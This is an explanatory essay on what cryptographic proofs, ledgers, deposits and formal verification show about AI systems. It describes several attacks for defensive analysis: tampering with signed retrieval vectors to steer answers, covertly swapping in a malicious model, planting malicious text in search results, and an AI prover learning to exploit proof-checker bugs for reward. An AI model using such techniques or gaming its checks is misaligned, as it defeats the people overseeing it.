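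A model can also provably meet a fairness measure without being fair. A company might prove that its model approves a treatment for 30% of applicants in each of two groups. The model could still pick the sickest applicants in one group and choose at random in the other. Other measures would reveal this, but fairness measures can conflict, so the company has to choose which to satisfy.

The value of the score depends on the test data. If the company knew the cases in advance, it could train the model to memorise them, so it should commit to the weights before anyone chooses the test. The answers recorded as correct may also be wrong. If past doctors gave some patients too little pain relief, a model that repeats this mistake will score well.

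Random sampling can answer some of these worries. Suppose the hospital draws 5,000 cases at random from its own patients after the company has committed, and the model gets 98% right. Its accuracy on all such patients is then within about 0.4 percentage points of that figure, with 95% confidence. The hospital no longer has to take on trust that the test cases resemble the ward, at least until the ward's patients change. Someone still has to choose the score and judge the quality of the recorded answers.

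### Earlier work on programs and their properties

*Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble, 2004) argues that someone who asks a computer to attest to its software usually cares about what the software does. A hash is a poor guide to that, because it changes with every update, even one that leaves the relevant behaviour alone, and two quite different programs may both have the property that matters. The paper proposes that a trusted third party certify which configurations have a given property, so that a computer can attest to the property instead. Someone still has to examine the configurations, and anyone who relies on the certificate has to trust that examination.

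In the same year, *Semantic Remote Attestation*, by Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz, proposed instead that a trusted virtual machine, which is a program that runs other programs, should check and report on aspects of their behaviour. This works for properties that a machine can check, such as whether a program follows a rule about where it may send data. It would not work for harm to a patient unless someone first defined harm as a rule that a machine could check.

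In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues proposed using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to let citizens check that an agency had decided cases by a consistent procedure, even if it had good reasons to keep the details secret. The agency would commit to its rule before it knew who the applicants were, and later prove that it had applied the same rule to each of them. If the procedure involves chance, as in a visa lottery, nobody with an interest in the result should control the random numbers.

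Kroll and colleagues called this procedural regularity. It prevents an official from changing the rule to keep out a particular applicant. But an agency could still apply an unjust rule consistently, and Kroll and colleagues did not claim that procedural regularity establishes substantive fairness. They treated the content of the rule as a separate problem, to be addressed through system design and political and legal oversight.

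### Signed parts that don't match

A signature can cover every part of a product without showing that the parts belong together. *Signed but Steerable* studied this in offline AI systems that look up answers in packs of documents. Each passage in a pack comes with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system gives the model the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. Publishers include the vectors because computing them on a small device is slow.

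The publisher signs both the text and the vectors, but the signature doesn't show that the vectors came from the text. A dishonest insider could change the vectors to influence which passages the model reads, without changing the approved text. In one experiment, such tampering reduced the share of correct answers from 75% to 39%, even though the device checked that each vector was roughly right.

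The simplest remedy is for the device to discard the vectors it received and compute its own from the signed text. This took 73 seconds for 1,745 passages on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The best time to do it is when the device is idle, because checking even eight passages a second slowed the language model by 23% to 31%.

Large databases often store vectors in a compressed form, which makes rough comparisons almost useless because compression itself changes the vectors so much. *Signed but Steerable* recommends comparing the compressed codes instead:

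1. The verifier computes the vector from the text and compresses it with a trusted codebook, which defines what each code stands for.
2. It compares the result with the stored code. Each code covers a range of values, so tiny rounding differences rarely change it.
3. If its own value lies so close to a boundary that rounding could have tipped it over, the verifier also accepts the neighbouring code.
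4. It replaces the stored code with its own.

The last step prevents the publisher from using the vectors to influence the search. The verifier could skip the comparison and replace every vector, but then nobody would detect tampering with the database. In tests on three platforms, the method accepted every honestly computed vector.

The remedy works because the verifier checks the relation between text and vector directly, but this doesn't ensure that the text is true. The study also tried an automated screen for updates that quietly changed a fact, but the screening model tended to classify a near-copy as consistent with the original even when the fact had changed.

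### Who an agent is and how it will act

AI agents that make purchases or sign contracts need some form of identity, so that others know whom they are dealing with. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual components. An agent's identifier comes from a public key, so the agent can prove with a signature that the identifier is its own. A credential is a statement about the agent signed by someone else, such as an auditor. A delegation is a permission signed by a person or company, for example to spend up to £500 before Friday.

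A shop can use these tools to check that an order came from the hospital's agent, that the hospital authorised the agent to spend that much, and who has to pay. The tools don't show whether the order is sensible. If the agent orders 10,000 syringes when the ward needs 100, its signature is still valid, and the order is still authorised if the price is within the budget.

An agent's identity may not even show which model is acting. Ramil and colleagues point out that under existing schemes, someone could register an agent, build up its reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model. They propose adding a hash of the model and a record of its performance to the agent's identity, so that others can notice if its behaviour no longer fits. This would make a crude swap easier to detect, although a model that performed normally on everything measured could presumably still go undetected.

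Even if the model never changes, its past behaviour is only evidence about its future behaviour. An agent that has ordered supplies correctly for a year may do something else when it reads an email unlike any it has seen. But the shop or the bank can enforce a spending limit whatever the agent does. Verified identity also helps after something has gone wrong, because the hospital can't easily deny that it authorised the agent.

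### When identity is what people want to know

Sometimes a proof verifies exactly the property the user cares about. A customer who pays for an expensive model wants to know that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper one. Song lists other ways to save money at the customer's expense, such as reducing the precision of the weights, dropping earlier parts of a conversation or giving the model less time to reason. If a provider does this only occasionally, customers can't tell from the answers. With a proof, they can detect the substitution without anyone judging whether the cheaper model's answer was worse.

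The proven statement must still match what the customer bought. A proof about the weights alone would not rule out a different system prompt, so Song's design also commits the provider to its hidden prompts and sampling rule. The threat may also come from someone other than the provider. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly swap models to save money, and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

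Audits are perhaps the most important case for safety. Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator currently cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves. Suppose auditors find that the model with weights w passes their tests, and publicly commit to that result. If a proof then shows that an answer came from w, the patient who receives it knows that it came from the audited model, provided the auditors tested the same version with the same number format and system prompt. The proof does not show whether the tests were good.

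Cryptographic proofs can support safety, despite the complaint that they ignore it, because they let people rely on someone else's judgement of a model without having to trust the operator to keep using that model. Anthropic suggests that they could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Inspectors would then need another way to find undeclared computations, since an operator can attach valid proofs to all its permitted runs while carrying out a forbidden one elsewhere.

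## Does recording an AI system's actions on a ledger keep it in bounds?

A ledger can show that nobody has altered an AI system's records since the system wrote them, and a program running on the ledger can block a payment that breaks a fixed rule. But an unaltered record can still be false, and most harmful actions don't pass through the ledger. Some proposals add a deposit that an operator forfeits for cheating. The deposit deters only cheating that somebody can detect, and only if it is large enough.

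### Hash chains, consensus and smart contracts

In a hash chain, every record contains a hash of the one before it. If Rᵢ is the i-th record, eᵢ its content and H the hash function, then

Rᵢ = (eᵢ, H(Rᵢ₋₁)).

Suppose the hospital's third record shows a dose of 1,000 milligrams and someone later changes it to 400. The record's hash changes, so it no longer matches the hash stored in the fourth record. The forger can replace the hash in the fourth record, but then the fifth no longer matches, and so on to the end. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice the difference. Without an outside copy or signatures, the chain gives little protection against whoever keeps the log, because a computer can rebuild the chain quickly.

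A blockchain groups records into linked blocks and stores copies on many computers. The copies can briefly disagree. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of one computer publishing a block with transactions 1, 2 and 3 while another publishes a block with 1, 2 and 4. The computers need a consensus rule to settle on one version. Most networks wait for the next block and adopt whichever chain is then longer. If that chain lacks transaction 3, the transaction goes back into the queue. Users therefore wait for several more blocks before they treat a payment as final.

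Yaga and colleagues reject the common description of blockchains as immutable. On an open network, an attacker with more than half of the resources for producing blocks can outpace everyone else and replace recent blocks. On a private network, the owners can replace as many blocks as they like.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. The network's computers run it and must all get the same result. The hospital could put £500 into a contract that pays a supplier when a delivery report arrives, and neither side could then block the payment.

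These tools keep records in order, make tampering detectable, get the network to agree on what the records contain, and execute coded terms automatically. That is nearly everything a balance in the blockchain's own currency needs, because owning the money means that the network agrees you own it. But ten thousand computers can agree on an entry recording that a nurse gave 400 milligrams when she gave 1,000. Inferring that an entry is true because everyone has the same copy is a category error, since it treats a property of the record as a property of the event. Even if the entry is true, the dose may be wrong for the patient.

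### Facts from outside

A smart contract can't look up outside data. It depends on an oracle, which NIST (2026), the US standards agency, defines as an external service or mechanism that feeds such data into smart contracts. If a warehouse scanner logs an empty box as 100 syringes, the hospital's contract pays the supplier. Yaga and colleagues call this the oracle problem: sensors malfunction, people make mistakes or lie, and nobody can tell from the blockchain alone whether a shipment took place. Three independent scanners would help if one broke, but not if all three read the same wrong label.

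Yaga and colleagues acknowledge that every digital system has this problem. A smart contract makes it worse by acting on the bad data automatically. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a $1.78 million loss at Moonwell, a blockchain-based lending service, after someone misconfigured an oracle.

A working ledger can hold many false entries, as a reputation system for AI agents shows. The ERC-8004 standard lets agents register on a blockchain and collect public ratings, so that strangers can decide whether to deal with them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains, from the launch in January 2026 to May 13.

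| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removal of the flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but the software enforces this by comparing blockchain addresses, and one person can have many. Reviewers may attach proof that they paid for the service. Requiring this proof would make fake reviews more expensive, although an owner could still pay himself from a second address. None of these failures involved tampering with the ledger, which stored fake and real reviews alike.

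### EigenAI: deposits and challenges

*EigenAI* proposes to keep the operators of AI models honest by putting their money at risk. It works as follows:

1. A customer signs a request that fixes the model, the software, the type of GPU and the seed for any random choices.
2. The operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the output, and publishes them with a signed receipt that contains their hashes.
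3. For a set period, anyone may challenge the result.
4. After a challenge, a committee of verifiers, chosen in proportion to their own deposits, reruns the request inside trusted hardware. Each member votes on whether the two outputs match byte for byte.
5. If at least two thirds of the votes confirm a match, the result stands. Otherwise the operator forfeits its deposit, part of which goes to the challenger and the verifiers, and the committee's majority answer replaces the disputed one.

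Verifiers repeat the work only when someone asks, so the system needs little extra computation. In tests, deterministic inference added about 1.8% to the response time. The scheme assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the deposits. Honest operators also depend on this assumption, because the voting rule could let dishonest members with just over a third of a committee's votes make an honest operator forfeit its deposit.

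*EigenAI* says that developers can use this to build "sovereign" agents, such as trading bots and judges for prediction markets, with the result that "every misbehavior is penalized". Its formal definition of integrity is much narrower, requiring only that the published output come from running the declared model on the declared request. Misbehaviour here means that an operator departed from that computation, regardless of what the agent did.

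Even this kind of misbehaviour pays if the deposit is too small. Let g be what an operator gains by cheating, s its deposit and q the chance of detection. If detection also cancels the gain, the expected profit is

(1 − q)g − qs,

so cheating pays when (1 − q)g exceeds qs. With a deposit of 10,000 and q = 0.5, the scheme deters only gains below 10,000. *EigenAI* uses this formula in its text, but the caption to one of its diagrams gives a stricter condition, q > g/s. That is the right condition if the cheat keeps the gain even when caught, since the expected profit is then g − qs. For a deposit of 10,000, the two formulas give these limits:

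| Chance of detection | Largest gain deterred if the cheat loses it when caught | Largest gain deterred if the cheat keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 1,111 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 101 | 100 |

The right-hand column matters because *EigenAI* recommends the system especially for outputs that trigger irreversible actions. A bank can hold a payment until the challenge period ends, but a patient may need a dose before then.

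The attacker's gain is also hard to estimate. Eigen Labs, the company behind EigenAI, points out that a protocol can't account for every way to profit from an attack, such as a bet elsewhere that a price will fall. It suggests making the deposit larger than the harm to users, so that the forfeited money can compensate them. This avoids guessing the attacker's gain, but it works only for losses that money can compensate. Deposits also do little to prevent honest mistakes or deter a saboteur who is willing to lose the money.

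### A harmful answer that costs nothing

Suppose an operator runs the faulty dosing model, which recommends 1,000 milligrams for a patient who can safely take 400, and someone challenges the result. Every honest verifier reruns the model, gets 1,000 and votes that the outputs match, so the operator keeps its deposit. A larger deposit wouldn't change this, because the verifiers check only whether the outputs match. If the operator had noticed the overdose and published 400 instead, it would have lost its deposit, because the verifiers would still have gotten 1,000.

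Eigen Labs divides faults into four kinds. Anyone can establish an objective fault by mathematics or cryptography. Intersubjective faults are ones that all reasonable observers would agree on, such as withholding data. Some faults are visible only to the victim, such as a leak of private information. Subjective faults are matters of opinion, such as a poor choice of the best restaurant in New York. Eigen Labs says that smart contracts can punish only objective faults. For intersubjective faults, it proposes that a challenger create a second version of its currency in which the offenders have lost their deposits, and that users decide which version to value. It leaves out the other two kinds.

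A gross overdose might well count as an intersubjective fault, since competent doctors would agree about it. A deposit scheme could therefore punish some harmful outputs, but people would have to judge the dose, and *EigenAI*'s committee does not do that. The hospital could instead make an operator forfeit its deposit whenever a dose exceeds the table's limit. Exceeding the limit would be an objective fault, but the table still has no column for kidney function. Whether a model shares out a scarce drug fairly is closer to the restaurant question.

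### Certificates and an interaction ledger

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) sets three requirements for agents that pick up new tools and pass work to one another. An agent's certificate must cover its model and all its tools, so that any change requires fresh authorisation. Outsiders must be able to check that the agent ran the declared model. Every interaction must leave a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

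Each record names the sending and receiving agents and contains hashes of their certificates, the input, the output and the previous record. Both agents sign it. If a research agent and a writing agent later disagree about what one sent the other, an investigator can compare the disputed text with the signed hash. In Zhou's current version, one trusted organisation, such as the company that deploys the agents, keeps the ledger, which need not be a blockchain. The signatures and hashes expose any alteration, but Zhou has to assume that the organisation won't leave records out. A missing record breaks the trail for every later agent in the chain.

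Zhou tested the system on a team of five agents that made real calls to Claude models. The system detected all seven attacks, including an unauthorised tool, a swapped model and an altered log. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs and added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about a minute.

Zhou claims that the three requirements together leave none of 12 listed attacks undefended, but counts prevention, detection and later tracing all as defence. The system prevents an agent from using an unauthorised tool and detects changes to old records. When an attacker plants malicious text in an agent's search results, the agent can still act on it, and the ledger only helps investigators trace afterwards where the text came in. Zhou acknowledges this, and says that the framework governs identity and capability and leaves the content of data flows to other methods.

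Another of Zhou's claims goes too far. To check for a substituted model, a verifier reruns the declared model on n randomly chosen prompts and compares the answers. If all n comparisons pass, then with 99% confidence the share of prompts on which the two models would noticeably differ is at most

1 − 0.01^(1/n),

which is 2.3% for 200 prompts. Zhou calls this a "probabilistic safety certificate", but it limits only how often the agent departs from the declared model, which may itself be dangerous. And if the model is a substitute, the attacker may need only one prompt in the remaining 2.3%.

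### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker began to drain it. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, explained that the attacker called the "split" function and then called it again from inside the first call, collecting ether, Ethereum's currency, many times in a single transaction. This was like a cash machine accepting a second withdrawal before subtracting the first from the balance. Yaga and colleagues put the theft at $50 million.

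The network ran the code exactly as written. Fortune (2016) quoted a letter in the attacker's name, whose author said they had studied the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting and "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether. If the code was the whole agreement, the claim had some merit. But most investors had presumably meant to join a fund that would pay each of them once. Szilágyi (2016) reported in *DAO Wars* that Ethereum's users disagreed even about whether there was a problem to fix.

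A group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to steal the money back and partly succeeded, according to Fortune. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change of rules that old software rejects. Wilcke wrote in *To fork or not to fork* (2016), a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that "no decision is the right one" and that no single body could decide for everyone. On July 20 the new software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the rescuers' contracts into a refund contract. Roughly 85% of miners, who produce the blocks, supported the fork, according to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016).

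The rest continued with the old rules, under the name Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers now shared the same early history but recorded different owners for the money. The users of each agreed on its contents, and nobody could secretly alter either. To choose between them, people had to decide whether the investors were bound by the code or by what they had meant it to do.

### When permanence gets in the way

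Permanent records help auditors, because a hospital can't quietly delete the log of an overdose when the family complains. They also make mistakes harder to repair. For plain information, Yaga and colleagues describe adding a later entry that replaces the earlier one and keeping both. This works if a nurse enters the wrong weight, but less well if she enters one patient's diagnosis in another's file, since the diagnosis stays visible.

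Zhou avoids that problem by storing only hashes. The hospital can then delete the text, but after that nobody can tell what the hash stood for. *EigenAI* promises to keep its encrypted evidence available throughout the challenge period, but an injury may come to light months later.

Payments are harder to correct than information. If a hospital's agent pays the wrong supplier, a new entry can return the money only if the supplier signs it, and the people who run a network won't change its rules to help one hospital. A contract can include a delay or an emergency stop, but then its users must trust whoever controls the stop.

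### Evidence and prevention

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes agents that halt when their behaviour drifts too far and can't restart until an authorised person signs a decision. The halt can prevent harm. The signed record shows who ended the halt and also covers the system's evidence about it. In a test with nine kinds of attack on 200 such records, the verifier detected every attack. But Fernandez calls the record an accountability mechanism and says it does not control access. An authorised person can sign a malicious decision, and the signature will still be valid.

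Evidence can prevent harm indirectly. People tend to be more careful when others can trace their decisions, and investigators can fix the problems they find. But neither effect does much to stop an agent that has just read a malicious email and is about to act on it.

A smart contract can block some actions. Like a bank, it can enforce a spending limit by refusing any payment from an agent's wallet that would take the total over budget. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) recommends such limits, along with lists of approved payees, time limits and a way to revoke the agent's authority. It recommends placing these controls as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. They apply only to what passes through the wallet, so the agent could still email a patient's file to a stranger.

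### Dealing with strangers

Gong says that blockchain "does not make agents trustworthy" and does not solve manipulation by malicious text, legal responsibility or poor governance. The case for it is that it can make it easier to deal with strangers. In one of Gong's examples, an agent that monitors financial risk needs a price feed. It checks that the seller is on an approved list and that the fee is within its limit. It then pays, receives a signed delivery receipt and attaches the receipt to its report. The two agents' owners don't need to open accounts or negotiate a contract first. If the owners later disagree, they can both refer to the same record of the payment.

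That record would not show whether the prices were accurate. Gong would have the wallet handle fixed limits and leave harder judgements, such as whether a permitted seller is also suitable, to other checks and sometimes to a person. An agent's action can also be "compliant but harmful because the rule was poorly designed", and a perfect record of compliance would not help the victim.

A hospital that only wants a log its staff can't secretly rewrite doesn't need a blockchain. It could keep a hash chain and send the latest hash to a regulator every evening. A shared ledger is more useful when several organisations need the same record and none of them would let another keep it.

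## What does a formal proof about software, a neural network or an agent show?

A formal proof can show that a program obeys a precise rule on every possible input, which testing and record-keeping can't. This has worked very well for some small but important programs. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the program, so it applies to the running machine only if that description is accurate. Proofs about neural networks cover much narrower properties. A system that checks an agent's actions one at a time may block nearly every forbidden action while the task still goes wrong.

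### Provers and checkers

A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and then checks them. The user states a theorem in a formal language, and a mathematician, a search program or a language model supplies a proof. Nobody needs to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof, because a small separate program, the checker, tests each step against fixed rules of logic, such as the rule that Q follows from P and "if P, then Q". If any step fits no rule, the checker rejects the proof.

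In the earlier safeguard, the hospital's software prints the smaller of a model's suggested dose m and the table's limit L. To prove that the printed dose never exceeds L, a prover can consider two cases. If m is at most L, the software prints m. Otherwise it prints L. The checker confirms that these cases cover every possibility and that the printed dose is at most L in each.

The length of a proof matters little when a machine checks it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's proof of the theorem is 13 million lines of Lean, a popular proof assistant. Nobody could read all of it, but finding out what it establishes only requires reading the theorem's statement and the definitions used there.

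That reading still takes care. According to slides from Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a common library for compressing data, into Lean and proved the result correct. Leaving out a condition on file size, the theorem is

decompress(compress(D)) = D for every file D.

Users want their files back intact, but the theorem doesn't show that the files get any smaller. A program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy this equation.

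### Bugs in the checker

Anyone who relies on a proof has to trust the checker, so developers keep it small. Lean also has several independent checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, and events in the summer of 2026 showed why that helps.

On July 22, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program running alongside the official checker make the checker accept a false theorem, but the recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs still worked. A fix for a bug that did defeat this procedure followed six days later. Ramana Kumar had found that the checker skipped part of its work on certain complicated definitions, so it could accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows (Lean, 2026).

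*postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes how a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, passed Lean's official checker. It also passed a week-old version of the main independent checker because of an unrelated bug there. In September, Trail of Bits displayed a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem marked as checked. The bug that allowed this was outside the checker, in the software that tells the user whether a proof has passed.

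Honest provers are unlikely to hit such bugs by accident, but an AI prover may not be honest. If its developers reward it whenever the checker accepts a proof, it may learn to exploit a bug in the checker, much as the coding agent described earlier learned to regenerate its test data instead of storing it. Running several up-to-date checkers makes this harder. *Lean4Lean* goes further by implementing a checker in Lean and proving parts of it correct, and the work has already exposed one bug that could have let false theorems through.

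### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the program that decides which other programs may use the processor and which parts of memory they may touch. Its main proof compares two sets of behaviours:

B(code) ⊆ B(specification).

The code can do only what the specification allows. If the specification never lets one application overwrite another's memory without permission, neither does the code. A further proof connects the C code to the binary instructions that the processor executes, so users don't have to trust the compiler that translated it. Other proofs show that applications can't change or learn each other's data without authorisation. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, completed this set for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026.

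seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel into the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, don't overwrite the kernel.
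- For the proof about secrets, information leaks only through the channels in the model.

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. They therefore claim only that the proof covers leaks through the kernel's memory, not leaks through timing.

A theorem's conditions can also be inconvenient to meet. The proof about secrets used to require a timetable that gave each group of applications a set amount of processor time and stayed fixed for the whole life of the system. Developers found this hard to work with, so Proofcraft wrote and verified a version, announced in June 2026, that can switch timetables, for example after start-up.

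The seL4 developers report that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a functional error in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code, though they have found small defects in every class of its unverified code. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an AI pipeline had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. Linux is thousands of times larger and does far more, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but nobody has found anything similar in seL4's verified code.

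A hospital could use the seL4 kernel to run its dosing program on the same computer as a web browser. If a virus infected the browser, the kernel would stop it from altering the dosing program, unless the hospital's engineers had given the browser permission to do so. The dosing program could still recommend an overdose, because seL4's proof covers the isolation of programs and not the advice they give.

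### Bugs around verified programs

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to act as one even when some crash or messages go missing. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes of such systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs.

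| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A line break in a customer's text made the server carry out an extra command |
| Verification tools | 3 | When one tool crashed, another reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A server that obeyed the same request twice would still have passed |
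| Verified protocols | 0 | None in more than eight months of searching |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. The line-break bug also mismatched later replies with requests, so a request for one item returned the value of another. In a hospital, a doctor might ask for one patient's record and receive someone else's.

The duplicate-request bug was a gap in the specification, not a fault in the code. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and the server had a feature that ignored the second copy. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. The developers replied that they had known this and had never meant the specification to cover duplicates. But a hospital ordering 100 syringes through the server would probably expect the specification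 to rule out a duplicate order.

One crash came from code that a tool had generated from the verified program itself. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory while listing the requests the first had missed. The proof did not rule this out because it was about mathematical functions, which never run out of memory.

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is strong evidence in favour of verification. When Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in every system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a verified component breaks its specification only if the programmers make a mistake and another mistake in the specification or the tools hides it. The code around the component has no such protection, so the team built tests for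 the places where verified and unverified parts meet. These tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

The AI-written version of zlib fits the same pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing it, which means feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it fail. According to an excerpt on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code. The two bugs found were both outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the support code that Lean programs run on.

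### The Perseverance landing

When the Perseverance rover descended to Mars in February 2021, a navigation system worked out its position by comparing camera images with a map. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had checked the system's design with a tool called Questa PropCheck. This kind of tool searches every state the design can reach, while a simulation covers only the scenarios engineers think of. It can therefore rule out violations of the stated properties for all "legal" inputs, meaning those the engineers have allowed for.

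The rover landed safely, but nobody had proved that it would. The check did not cover the parachute, the wind, the accuracy of the map or the chance that a transistor would fail during the descent. Roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed. One analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so a perfect program would still leave about four fifths of it.

### The dispute over program verification

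Computer scientists and philosophers were already debating the limits of such proofs in the 1970s. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work, finding mistakes along the way. They predicted that nobody would read proofs about programs, which are long and dull, and that such proofs would therefore never earn the same trust.

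Proof assistants largely answer this objection, because they check every line of a proof mechanically. But they don't check whether the theorem is the right one to prove. People still have to judge that, and the social process helps them do it. For example, outsiders had to read a verified server's specification and discuss it with its developers before they noticed that the server could have carried out the same request twice.

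Smith (1985) pointed out that a proof relates a program to a specification, and that both rely on a simplified model of the world, while the computer acts on the world itself. His example was the early-warning system at Thule, Greenland, which in 1960 mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. Engineers can reply that bridge builders also use simplified models, and most of their bridges stand. That reply is good where engineers have tested their models and added a margin for error, but much weaker for a system that will operate in conditions nobody has studied. The central question for guaranteed safe AI is whether a model can cover an AI system's effects on its surroundings.

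Fetzer's (1988) philosophical objection rests on the difference between a program as text and a program running on a machine. An ideal machine obeys the text by definition, so a proof can show what it would do, but people can learn how a physical machine behaves only from experience. On this view, it is a category error to treat a proof about the text as a proof about the running program.

seL4's developers accept much of this. They write that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that their proof doesn't apply if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. Their record nevertheless supports Paulson's reply that people can test the premise connecting a theorem to a machine. For more than 15 years, on real hardware, the verified code has done what the proof predicted. The developers have also shortened the list of premises by extending the proof from C to binary code. Fetzer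 was right that no theorem can remove the last premise, but a well-tested premise can still be a good reason to trust a machine.

### Robustness certificates for neural networks

A neural network is also a program, but verifying it raises a different difficulty. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a tumour. If they could, they might not need the network. Researchers therefore usually prove a property that they can define without knowing the right answer, called local robustness. Let N(x) be the class that the network gives to an input x, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". The network is locally robust at x, for changes of up to ε, if

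N(x′) = N(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

In words, nobody can change the answer by adjusting each number in the input by at most ε.

Take a very simple network that reads two measurements, a and b, and computes the score 2a − b. It answers "infection" if the score is positive. For a patient with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is 1.5. Now suppose that each measurement could be wrong by up to e. The score is lowest when a falls by e and b rises by e:

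2(1 − e) − (0.5 + e) = 1.5 − 3e.

This is positive as long as e is below 0.5. Three lines of algebra have thus covered infinitely many possible inputs.

The certificate doesn't show that the patient has an infection. If the patient is healthy, it guarantees that the network will keep giving the same wrong answer despite small errors in measurement. It also covers only this patient, and only changes of this size and kind. Turning an X-ray by a few degrees can change many pixels substantially, though a doctor would see the same bone. Conversely, if a hairline fracture changes each pixel by less than ε, a certificate for the healthy image guarantees that the network will miss the fracture.

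Larger networks are much harder to verify. Many consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a verifier can't determine which of these a unit will do, it has to consider both cases, and 50 such units give about 10¹⁵ combinations. The exact problem is NP-hard. Verifiers often save time by calculating a range of possible values for each unit instead. Suppose that two units both copy an input a, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and that the network subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1, so its output is always 0.1. A verifier that uses only these ranges calculates that the output lies between −0.9 and 1.1, so it can't certify that the output is positive. Such a verifier is sound but not complete, meaning that it never certifies a false property but misses some true ones. Better verifiers keep track of how units are related, or divide the inputs into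 smaller regions and check each separately.

One of the larger networks in the annual competition for these tools is VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, which entrants check only for very small changes to the image. Statistical methods can be applied more easily to large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) added random noise to many copies of each photograph, classified the copies and took the most common answer. They certified a correct answer for 49% of test photographs, with 99.9% confidence for each certificate. The permitted change was small enough that, spread evenly over the picture, it would alter each colour value by little more than a thousandth of the full range.

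Some language models are thousands of times larger than VGG16, and replacing a word isn't a small numerical change in any obvious sense. Changing a word may also call for a different answer, as when a nurse adds "not" to a sentence. Even some leading supporters of provable AI safety doubt that anyone will verify such models directly. They propose putting a gatekeeper between the model and the world to limit what the model does without anyone having to understand it.

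### Rules checked before each action

In the most ambitious version of this idea, the model must supply a proof with every action, and the gatekeeper runs a proof checker. Most existing systems are simpler. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email or making a payment, and a program checks it against a list of rules before allowing it. Vendors often sell these programs as "deterministic guardrails".

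A rule of this kind can give a real guarantee over any number of steps. Let s be the amount that the hospital's agent has spent so far and B its budget. The gatekeeper allows a payment p only if

s + p ≤ B.

The agent starts with s = 0, which is within the budget, and every permitted payment keeps the total within it. By induction, no series of payments can exceed B, even if the model is malicious. This holds as long as every payment goes through the gatekeeper and the gatekeeper adds them up correctly.

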